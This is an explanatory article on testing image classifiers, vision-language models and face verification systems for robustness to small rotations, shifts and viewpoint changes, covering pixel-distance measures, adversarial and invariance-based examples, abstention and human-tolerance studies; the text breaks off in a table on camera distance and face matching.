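# Testing vision and face verification models against small rotations, shifts and viewpoint changes

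## How small movements change an image and what a model does with it

Geometric robustness is the degree to which a computer vision model's output stays the same when the content of a picture moves slightly, as when a phone tilts by a few degrees or a camera points slightly to the left. People barely notice such movements, but they can change a trained model's answer. Researchers test for this by moving the picture's content and comparing the output before and after. The models tested include image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. They also include vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and face verification systems, which decide whether two photographs show the same person.

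Small movements are geometric transformations, which change where things appear in an image but not their colour or texture. In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) call them more natural than added noise because an ordinary change of viewpoint can produce them.

### An image as a grid of numbers

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a rectangular table of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. *A Borsuk-Ulam theorem for digital images* (2015) uses the example of a small reproduction of one of Monet's haystack paintings, stored as a table of 150 by 118 numbers. A colour photograph needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 dataset, takes 3,072 numbers. Researchers often rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1.

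Moving the picture means writing those numbers into different cells of the table. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, give the rule for a turn followed by a shift:

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Here (u, v) is a pixel's position, measured from the centre of the image, and (u′, v′) is its new position. The image turns by an angle θ and shifts by δu and δv pixels along the two axes. When θ is zero, the rule gives a plain shift.

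Rotating an image about its centre moves pixels near the edge farther than pixels near the middle. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, a 3-degree rotation moves a pixel 100 places to the right of the centre from (100, 0) to about (99.9, 5.2), a distance of more than five pixels. A pixel 10 places from the centre moves only about half a pixel.

Positions such as (99.9, 5.2) fall between pixels, so the software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones (bilinear interpolation). It also has to fill the corners that the rotation leaves empty, often with black. A rotation too slight for anyone to notice can change most of the numbers in the table.

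### Kinds of movement

| Transformation | Where a pixel at (u, v) goes | A typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | (u + δu, v + δv) | A camera that points slightly to one side |
| In-plane rotation | (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ) | A tilted phone |
| Scaling | (su, sv), with s the enlargement | A subject nearer to the lens |
| Shear | (u + kv, v), with k the slant | A fast pan with a sensor that reads row by row |
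| Perspective change | ((au + bv + c)/(gu + hv + 1), (du + ev + f)/(gu + hv + 1)), with a to h fixed numbers | A flat road sign seen from the side |
| Out-of-plane rotation | No rule in u and v alone | A head that turns to the side |

Shifts, in-plane rotations, scalings and shears can combine into an affine transformation, which keeps parallel lines parallel (Girod, 2013, *Geometric Mapping*). Scaling a picture and then shifting it gives a different result from shifting it and then scaling it. Under a perspective change, lines remain lines, but parallel lines need not stay parallel, according to the University of Washington's lecture slides *Geometric transformations*. For example, the top and bottom edges of a road sign converge in the image when the camera is well to one side.

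The perspective formula describes exactly how a new camera position changes the picture of a flat object. A face is not flat, so when a head turns, one ear disappears and the other comes into view, along with skin that cannot be recovered by rearranging the pixels of the original photograph. Testing a model on out-of-plane rotation therefore requires new photographs, a three-dimensional model of the object, or software that generates the missing surface. A single picture is enough to produce everything else in the table.

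### Adversarial examples and pixel distance

Much of the research on robustness began with changes made directly to pixel values rather than with movements. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified pictures and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would make a network output a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every picture they tried, usually too faint to see, and called the resulting pictures adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the term in nearly the same sense, for a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, for which the model gives the wrong output.

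An adversarial example x′ for an image x has to meet two conditions. The model must give x′ a different label from x, and x′ must look like x to a person. Checking the labels is easy. Visual likeness is another matter, and Engstrom and colleagues remark that a rigorous definition would require a formal account of human perception. Most researchers have settled for a distance between the two tables of numbers, with a small limit ε:

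‖x − x′‖ₚ = (|x₁ − x′₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − x′₂|ᵖ + … + |xₙ − x′ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

This is the ℓp norm of the difference. One picture's n numbers are x₁ to xₙ, the other's are x′₁ to x′ₙ, and p sets the kind of distance. With p = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest change to any single number, which is written ℓ∞. By convention, ℓ0 counts how many numbers differ.

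Shifting an image by one pixel can change its pixel values as much as possible, even though a person sees the same pattern. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black (0) and white (1). If the image shifts one pixel to the right and the pattern continues at the left edge, every black column turns white and every white column turns black. All 3,072 values change by 1, so the ℓ0 distance is 3,072, the ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √3,072, or about 55.4. These are the largest distances possible between two images of this size with values from 0 to 1. A second shift of one pixel to the right restores the original image, and all three distances return to zero.

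A plain grey rectangle, whose values are all 0.5, has an ℓ2 distance of only about 27.7 from the original stripes, half that of the shifted copy, even though the pattern has vanished. Shifting this image by one pixel swaps black and white. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2022) points out that, after such a swap, a pixel-wise measure would count every other possible image as more similar to the original than the swapped one.

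The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that small shifts produce very large ℓ2 distances because a dark pixel may replace a light one wherever an edge moves. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes in two slightly rotated and shifted 32 by 32 pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and at least one had changed by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1. The ℓ2 distance was less extreme, at 15.8 or more out of a possible 55.4, but all three figures were far above the limits used in earlier studies. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the comparison on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and found no picture whose scaled, rotated and shifted copy fell within the usual limits.

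Two pictures can also look different when the pixel distance between them is small. Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, a change comparable to earlier ℓ0 attacks, and chose the pixels to mislead people as well as the network. Their participants named the right digit only 3% of the time. Pixel distance, whether small or large, therefore does not reliably show whether two pictures look alike.

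The ℓ2 distance between two images also doesn't measure how far an object has moved. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give the example of an object on a black background. Once the object no longer overlaps its original position, moving it farther across the image or rotating it doesn't change the distance. The practical solution is to limit the movement itself, in degrees, pixels or percentage of enlargement, instead of the change in pixel values.

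### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier is a function f that takes all the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*). An image encoder instead outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and other software compares embeddings using a similarity score.

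Write T for a transformation, such as a shift of three pixels. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines the two properties for shifts, and the definitions carry over to other movements:

Invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x)

Equivariance: f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

A model that detects whether a picture contains a face should be invariant to the face's position, which doesn't affect the correct answer, while a model that draws a box around the face should be equivariant, meaning that the box moves with the face. A classifier's scores can change considerably without changing its label, so invariance of the label is a weaker property than invariance of the scores.

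Developers had reasons to expect that shifting a picture would not change a model's answer. Most vision models of the 2010s were convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small template of learned weights across the picture and records how well the pixels match it at each position. Because the template is the same everywhere, shifting the picture shifts the map of matches, at least away from the borders. Averaging the last map over all positions discards location, so the answer should stay the same. Training also seemed to help. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point to data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and resized copies of each picture to the training data so that the same content appears at many positions and sizes.

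Both reasons are weaker than they look. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in the training set. Augmentation can be expected to give only partial invariance. The convolutional argument fails because of aliasing, the error that arises when a layer samples its map of matches too coarsely for the detail in it. The argument is weaker still for rotation. When a picture is given a quarter turn, a convolutional layer's map of matches turns with it only if the layer's template looks the same after a quarter turn, and such a template responds the same way to vertical and horizontal edges.

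Evidence that trained networks lacked the expected invariance built up between 2015 and 2018. As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard were the first to observe that small rotations and shifts can change a network's answer. Their method, Manitest, starts from the original picture and tries increasingly large combinations of shift, rotation and scaling until the label changes. On CIFAR-10, they found that for pictures of average robustness or less, the altered copy was hardly distinguishable from the original. In November 2017, Kanbak and colleagues extended the search to networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. A month later, Engstrom and colleagues reported that rotations and shifts alone were enough to change a network's answer, and that a few random tries usually found one that did. In the same period, Tramèr and Boneh combined a slight rotation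 with changes to pixel values, and Xiao and colleagues displaced individual pixels along a smooth, optimised pattern. In May 2018, Azulay and Weiss reported that networks often changed their answer after a one-pixel shift, even when nobody had searched for a shift that would fool them.

### Face verification, from photograph to decision

Face verification compares two photographs, such as a passport picture and an image from a camera at a border gate, to determine whether they show the same person. A typical system works in five steps.

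1. A detector finds the face in each photograph and draws a box around it.
2. Alignment software locates the eyes, nose and mouth, then moves, turns and scales the face until they fall at standard positions.
3. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns each aligned face into an embedding.
4. The system computes the similarity of the two embeddings. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, use the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For embeddings scaled to length one, it lies between −1 and 1.
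5. If the similarity exceeds a threshold κ, the system accepts the pair as the same person. Otherwise it rejects the pair.

With g for the encoder and a and b for the two aligned faces, the system accepts when ⟨g(a), g(b)⟩ > κ.

A face verification system can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. If the system accepts 10 out of 10,000 different-person pairs, its false match rate is 0.1%. A higher threshold κ rejects more impostors but also more legitimate users, so neither rate means much without the other and the value of κ.

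Alignment should cancel a shift, an in-plane rotation or a change of scale if it locates the eyes, nose and mouth correctly. It cannot undo an out-of-plane rotation, because it only rearranges the pixels already in the image. Any movement that remains after alignment changes the embedding, but this matters to the user only if it moves the similarity across the threshold κ. Tests commonly alter only one of the two photographs, as in cases like the border gate, where the passport photograph stays fixed.

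Suppose the match threshold κ is 0.40 and a slight turn of the head lowers the similarity score by 0.04. A same-person pair that scored 0.75 still passes, but one that scored 0.42 drops to 0.38, and the system rejects a legitimate user. Movement can also raise a score. If it lifts the score for two strangers from 0.39 to 0.41, the system wrongly accepts them as the same person.

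## Deciding which changes should leave the answer the same

When a small movement changes a model's answer, the change is a mistake only if the correct answer stayed the same. At a border gate, the correct answer stays the same when a traveller tilts their head, because they are still the same person. A model that reads digits or answers questions about pictures is harder to judge, because some correct answers depend on which way up the picture is.

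### Reasons to require a fixed answer

The simplest reason to expect the same answer is that the scene has not changed. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and it answered "yes". When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, the model answered "no". The butterflies had not changed, so a tester can tell that one of the answers is wrong without knowing how many butterflies there are.

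Small movements also happen without an attacker, such as when someone holds a camera carelessly and it tilts. Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by up to 30%. However, they rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, which is more than many cameras would ever move in use.

An attacker can exploit the same movements, and tilting a picture takes no special skill. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe how people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video or re-film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Their viewers put up with the result. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point to abundant evidence that real attackers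 use simple tactics. Robustness to slight movements would not stop all of these attackers, because a pirate can crop as much as the audience will tolerate.

### Answers that should change

A printed 6 becomes a 9 after half a turn, so a digit reader that ignores all rotation cannot tell the two apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example "Is the squirrel climbing up?", from a collection of questions about photographs. Here the developer also has to decide whether the question is about the image as shown or the scene that was photographed. Someone who notices that the photograph is upside down might still answer yes, because the squirrel was climbing up when the photograph was taken.

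In some tests, the correct answer depends on the movement. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell how many degrees an object has turned between two images. The nine possible answers range from 0 to 180 degrees, and each is correct equally often, so a model whose output didn't change with the rotation would score one in nine. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) uses pictures that people read as one thing upright and as another when rotated. Its reviewers removed any picture whose rotated view was too ambiguous or had several equally plausible but incompatible readings.

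Other outputs need to be equivariant, meaning they change along with the input. Face alignment software uses the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth to correct a tilted face, which helps keep the final decision the same. If those positions did not move with the face, the software would not correct the tilt.

Tolerance can also reduce accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues note that training on rotated and shifted copies sometimes lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) explains one reason tolerance and accuracy can conflict. If the label must stay fixed throughout a region around each picture, two pictures whose regions overlap cannot have different labels. A wide region therefore reduces accuracy wherever two classes lie close together. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) found that a single limit on pixel changes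 was too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures and needlessly small for others, and set a separate limit for each picture.

An operator may not need a tolerant model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented attacks and identifies other measures that could have reduced the risk of each. A factory can limit accidental movement by bolting its camera above the conveyor belt, and a phone app can reject a tilted photograph and ask for another. These controls work well for large movements but do little about shifts of one or two pixels, because hardly anyone can hold a camera that still, and rejecting every such photograph would leave almost none. The case for a tolerant model is therefore strongest for the smallest movements.

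### The chaining argument

It may seem safe, then, to require that a 1-degree turn never change the answer, whatever the input. With T for a 1-degree turn, the rule is:

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x

The turned picture T(x) is also an input, so the rule applies to it, and f(T(T(x))) = f(T(x)) = f(x). After 180 one-degree turns, the picture is upside down, and the rule still requires the original answer. If x is a printed 6, the model must therefore give the same label to a 9.

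Software blurs a picture slightly each time it rotates it, so the 180th copy might not be a clean 9. Someone could avoid this by photographing a printed 6, then turning the camera one degree farther for each of 180 more photographs. The last would show a sharp 9. Smaller steps would still turn the 6 into a 9, but would take more repetitions, such as 1,800 for steps of 0.1 degrees.

A model can safely ignore a small change if repeating it never changes the correct answer. Repeated one-pixel shifts can move a 6 across the picture without turning it into a 9, so a digit reader can safely ignore shifts of any size that keep the digit in view. A model that has to answer "Is the ball on the left blue?", another of Rosenfeld and colleagues' examples, can't safely ignore these shifts, because enough of them would move the ball to the right. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when rotated, so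 a model can label it "cat" at every angle.

A series of small changes to pixel values can turn any picture into any other. A model whose answer stayed the same after every small change, for every input, would therefore have to give all pictures the same answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use this constant classifier as their extreme case of a model that is useless even though no change to the input can alter its answer.

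Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, built large changes from chains of small ones, such as a 15-degree turn from three 5-degree turns. For each of a set of CIFAR-10 pictures, they searched for chains that would make a trained model assign the picture to another class. The results rarely looked like the other class, but many no longer looked like normal pictures at all. This suggests that a long chain is more likely to end in a picture with no clear answer than in one with a different answer. Their chains mixed rotations with other edits, so the finding doesn't show how often rotation alone ruins a picture.

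### Breaking the chain

One reply is to require robustness only around natural inputs, meaning pictures the system would actually receive. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) call a model locally robust at a picture if every input within a set distance gets the same label. They point out that no useful model can be locally robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between two labels. If only upright digits count as natural, a 6 turned by 30 degrees may fall within the range of the upright 6, but it does not get a range of its own, so the chain stops there.

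Limiting the rotation to a finite range does not help unless the starting points are also limited, because the chain used rotations of only one degree. Once the starting points are limited, the range can be fairly wide. Upright 6s and upright 9s are half a turn apart, so both can be rotated by any angle below 90 degrees in either direction without a 6 matching a 9. If people write their digits with a slant of up to 20 degrees either way, the gap between the most slanted 6 and the most slanted 9 is 140 degrees, and the rotation must stay below 70 degrees.

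Deciding which changes count as natural is difficult. Loose numbered balls in a tray can lie at any angle, so no range of rotations works for 6 and 9. People can't tell the two apart either, which is why manufacturers often underline the digits. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes that a model should keep its label constant around a picture only where an ideal predictor would. Nobody has an ideal predictor, and without one the proposed measure of error can't simply be computed from data. The human-tolerated range, which is how far a picture can change before people change their answers, can be measured and used in place of the ideal predictor.

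Another reply lets the model abstain. Leino and colleagues add an output, ⊥, which means "no answer". Two inputs within distance ε of each other may not receive different labels, but either may receive ⊥. Along the chain of photographs, a model could output 6 up to 80 degrees, ⊥ from 80 to 100 degrees, and 9 beyond that, so no single step leads from 6 to 9.

Their network decides when to abstain by using a limit on how quickly its scores can change. Suppose label j has the highest score, y_j, and a rival label i has the score y_i. If K_i and K_j are the most that the two scores can change per unit of distance, then within a distance ε the rival can gain at most K_i ε and the leader can lose at most K_j ε. The model withholds its answer if, for any rival,

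y_i + (K_i + K_j) ε > y_j

Leino and colleagues applied this to distances between pixel values. For rotation, a developer would need a limit on how much each score can change per degree.

Ordinary training is unlikely to leave such a gap between classes, according to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), so developers have to build it in. They also have to watch how often the model abstains, because a model that always abstains obeys the rule. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) warns that frequent abstention produces "don't know" for natural inputs as well. At a border gate, a withheld answer means a few seconds' delay and a second photograph. A moving car may not have time to try again, so a finite range around natural inputs is the more practical rule there.

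*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) offers a variant that needs no extra output. It requires the label to stay the same only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and it searches for the lowest threshold at which this rule holds for a given type and range of change. If a digit were rotated by about 90 degrees, a good digit reader would have low confidence, so the rule would not apply. The method also lets designers allow some label changes and forbid others. For example, they might accept a model no longer recognizing a tilted stop sign, but not labeling it a speed-limit sign.

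### Excessive invariance

A model can also ignore changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They compare the model with an ideal judge, in practice a person. A nuisance change, such as a shift, leaves the judge's label the same, while a semantic change alters it. An invariance-based adversarial example is a picture with a semantic change that doesn't alter the model's output.

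To make such pictures, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that runs backwards as well as forwards. Run forwards, it turns a picture into a long list of numbers. The first few are the scores for the labels, and the classifier does not use the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The new picture looked like the second one but had exactly the scores of the first. On ImageNet, the visible object changed while the probabilities of all 1,000 labels stayed the same. They found nearly the same failure in ResNet-152, a standard network that does not run backwards. They attribute the failure to ordinary training, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to choose the right label, but not for using all the relevant evidence.

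Training for robustness can make the problem worse. The 2019 work by Jacobsen and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended it. They made their pictures as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
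2. Rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Keep the version closest to the 8 in pixel values, perhaps a 3.
3. Find the pixels where the 8 and the 3 differ strongly, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy different combinations of clusters onto the 8, and use an image-generating model to pick the most convincing 3.

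The successful pictures differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A second method blended a test digit towards a digit of another class, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one, and checked how often models also gave the new label.

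| Change to the digit | Pictures with a new label, out of 100 | Agreement with people: undefended network | Agreement with people: five robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55 | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

Handmade pictures were more effective at the larger limit, where 88% of them received a new label. The figure of 55 is uncertain because Tramèr and colleagues also report 34 pictures that kept their old label and 18 without a consensus, which would make 107. The 2019 text gives 48 at the same threshold, which fits because it brings the total to 100.

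Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. But not every model was built to resist the kind of change in each row, and the middle row is based on only 21 pictures. In the 2019 results, the undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the first set, slightly less often than two of the robust models did, so the gap depends on which undefended network is used for comparison.

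Comparisons that keep the network's design fixed are more convincing. When Tramèr and colleagues trained one design against larger and larger pixel changes, its agreement with people fell. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that training against pixel changes lowered a network's agreement with people on handmade pictures from 80.0% to 57.9%.

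This happens because a model that keeps its label whenever no pixel changes by more than 0.4 must output 3 for every picture within that limit of a 3, including those that people read as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its label in this way for 87% of the MNIST test digits. On the 100 blended pictures at the 0.4 limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the limit included pictures whose correct label had changed.

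Rauter and colleagues reduced the conflict by training on both kinds of adversarial example at once. Their network resisted 79.0% of pixel attacks, compared with 88.9% after training on pixel attacks alone, and its answers matched people's on 71.0% of the handmade pictures, compared with 57.9%. The new labels had to come from people, because retraining an ordinary network with the labels that the picture-making algorithm had assigned cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

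The problem also affects colour photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures by changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, a common limit. From a small study with people, they estimated that about 10% of the resulting pictures no longer fitted their original labels.

### From pixel limits to rotations and shifts

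All of these tests of robust training used limits on pixel values, so they do not show that training on rotated or shifted pictures makes a model excessively invariant, and their percentages do not apply to that kind of training. A pixel limit allows hundreds of values to change independently, and some combinations change which digit the picture shows, whereas a rotation varies only the angle. Rotation is a problem when a rotated member of one class looks like a member of another, as with 6 and 9, M and W, or arrows that point left and right.

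When Tramèr and colleagues made the altered digits, they assumed that the small rotations and shifts in the second step preserved the label. They checked this with people and dropped the pictures that failed. They also found that adding small rotations and shifts to training against pixel changes made models agree with people more often, but the models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended one.

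Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with people's labels if every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different label. They prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could store a single example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. The proof covers any distance measure, so measuring movement in degrees instead of pixel values does not guarantee a limit that suits every picture. For example, a 30-degree turn leaves a 6 readable but can make a forward slash look like a vertical bar.

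A constant classifier, which gives every picture the same answer, would pass any geometric test that only checks whether answers stay the same, so a test set also needs pictures whose answers must change.

### Writing down the requirement

A developer can settle most of this before testing starts:

1. List every output of the system, including intermediate ones such as the face box and the positions of the eyes.
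2. For each output and each kind of movement, ask people whether the correct value changes. They should decide without seeing what the model does.
3. If the value stays the same, write "fixed" and the range over which this holds. If it changes, write "moves" and the rule that gives the new value.
4. If people cannot tell, or the picture no longer contains enough information, write "withheld" and what the system should do instead.
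5. For every entry marked "moves", add test pictures whose correct answers differ.

Rosenfeld and colleagues provide a useful rule for questions in words. Rotating the image can change the answer if the question is about a position within the frame, the direction in which something faces or moves, or an order such as "third from the right". It should not change the answer if the question is about an object's colour or a relation within the scene, such as whether a cup is on a table. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort questions by this rule, but its choices need checking. For example, it listed a question about whether a mural shows a woman with her right arm outstretched as sensitive to rotation, although turning the picture does not swap her arms.

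A completed list might look like this:

| Output | Small shift | Small in-plane rotation | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face box and eye positions | Move with the face | Move with the face | Withheld if the detector finds no face |
| Same-person decision | Fixed | Fixed | Withheld; the system asks for a new photograph |
| Digit label | Fixed | Fixed | Withheld near a quarter turn |
| "Is the ball on the left blue?" | Fixed until the ball nears the middle | Fixed until the ball nears the middle | Moves once the ball changes sides |
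| "How many degrees has the object turned?" | Fixed | Moves by the angle of the turn | Withheld if the object looks the same at several angles |

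## Setting the limits of plausible variation

Before testing whether a model's answer stays the same under small rotations, developers must decide how many degrees count as small. They can base this limit on what people tolerate, what the capture process should produce, or how often each movement occurs where the system will run. These methods can give very different limits. For example, people recognise a familiar face stretched to twice its height, but the photograph would fail any passport standard, and a working camera would almost never produce it.

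### Measuring what people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change to a picture should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's. Their example task was to decide whether a photograph contains a car. They turned the principle into a test in five steps:

1. Choose the changes. Hu and colleagues compared 50 transformations from two software libraries with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They kept eight: brightness, contrast, two kinds of colour change, blur, frost, noise and JPEG compression.
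2. Put every change on one scale, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and wash one out in a bright photograph. The scale, written Δv, is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an automatic estimate of how good the altered picture looks beside the original.
3. Show the pictures to people. About 2,000 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
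4. Sort the pictures by Δv and use a statistical test to find the point at which people do significantly worse. Everything below that point is the human-tolerated range.
5. Alter new pictures at random within the range, and compare the model's answers before and after.

Doing worse can mean making more mistakes or giving less consistent answers, so Hu and colleagues measured a separate limit for each, t_c and t_p. They then wrote two requirements:

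Correctness-preservation: A(Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ A(originals)

Prediction-preservation: S(Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ S(Δv ≤ ε)

A is the model's accuracy, and S is the share of altered pictures that get the same answer as their originals. ε is an amount of change so slight that only a small fraction of the altered pictures are changed less. The second requirement uses slightly altered pictures as its baseline because S would always be 100% for unaltered ones, and no model could be sure of matching that.

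An example from Hu and colleagues shows how the requirements differ. They took three photographs and made six copies in total, with altered brightness. ResNet50, a standard classifier, correctly classified one of the three originals and two of the six copies. Its accuracy was one third on both sets, so it preserved correctness. But it kept its original answer on all three of the least altered copies and only five of the six overall, so it failed to preserve its predictions. The prediction test needs no labels, so an operator can run it on pictures from the place of use.

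The measured limits vary widely. When the contrast changed, people stayed as accurate up to a Δv of 0.77, but their answers became less consistent beyond 0.28. For JPEG compression, the accuracy and consistency limits were both 0.94 on ImageNet photographs and both 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures. A limit measured on one dataset therefore doesn't apply to another, although random subsets of the ImageNet results gave similar curves.

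Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures were often slight, with accuracy falling by about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell 0.45 points, from 99.53% to 99.08%, with a margin of error of about 1 point. A model passes only if the drop plus the margin is zero or less, so a model that loses no accuracy can still fail if the sample is too small. The requirements also revealed different weaknesses. On compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, one model came second of seven for preserving accuracy and last for preserving its predictions.

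None of the eight changes moves anything in the picture. The Δv scale doesn't suit movement either, because VIF models a change as a local weakening of the image signal plus added noise, which does not describe a rotation. A tester can keep the rest of the procedure and sort the pictures by degrees of rotation or pixels of shift instead.

With the statistical test in the fourth step, a larger study can detect a smaller drop, so the human-tolerated range would shrink as the number of participants grew, even if people's eyesight stayed the same. It is better to decide beforehand how large a drop matters, such as two percentage points, and to recruit enough people to detect it.

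### Distorted faces

People can recognise familiar faces even when their proportions are heavily distorted. *Effects of geometric distortions on face-recognition performance* (Hole, George and colleagues, 2002) found that people recognised familiar faces just as well when the photographs were stretched to twice their height, but less well when they were turned upside down or sheared. Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces* reports that Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues compressed pictures of celebrities by 80% in width or height with almost no effect on recognition. Performance began to fall only with greater compression.

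These results surprised psychologists because many of them thought that people recognise a face by the distances between its features. Sandford and Burton (2014), in *Tolerance for distorted faces*, point out that a vertical stretch changes every angle in the face and every ratio between a height and a width. They asked people to correct the proportions of photographs that a computer had randomly stretched or squeezed. The average error was between 8% and 13%. People did no better with celebrities they knew than with strangers, and in one experiment they did slightly worse. The same task with plain squares produced an average error of 5.7%, so difficulty with the mouse doesn't fully explain the errors with faces.

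The evidence on shear is mixed. Sandford, Burton and White (2013), in *Transparency of Geometric Distortions in Face Identity*, stretched, sheared and twisted faces, and found that accuracy held up for both familiar and unfamiliar faces, although response times changed. Participants had to decide whether they knew the person, so they could correctly answer "unfamiliar" for a stranger without being able to tell that stranger from another.

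Tolerance also depends on what people are doing with the face. In *The shape of the face template*, Pongakkasira and Bindemann (2015) asked people whether a face was hidden in photographs of rooms. People found stretched faces more slowly than normal faces of the same area, and missed more of them. Faces stretched to twice their height without this correction for area seemed as easy to find as normal ones, but they were also twice as large, and larger faces are easier to find. Verification systems find a face and compare it in separate steps, so a single range based on human tolerance may not suit both.

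### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

Most of these studies used famous people, whereas a border officer usually compares two pictures of a stranger. Noyes and Jenkins (2017), in *Camera-to-subject distance affects face configuration and perceived identity*, tested how much familiarity matters. They photographed 18 students with a phone from 0.32 and 2.70 metres, in two sessions a week apart. They resized the photos so that the eyes were the same distance apart in every picture.

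The near and far pictures differ even after resizing. A close camera enlarges the nearest parts of a face more than those farther back, so the face appears to bulge, and a distant camera makes it look flatter. Relative to the distance between the eyes, the gaps between nose and mouth were larger in the far pictures, while the gaps between eyes and nose hardly changed. No single stretch of the whole picture can reproduce this uneven change.

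Forty-five other students then saw pairs of photographs for five seconds each and decided whether both showed the same person. About half had studied alongside the people in the photographs for over two years, and the rest had never seen them.

| Viewers and pairs | Correct, both pictures from the same distance | Correct, one near and one far |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers to the faces, same-person pairs | 97% | 69% |
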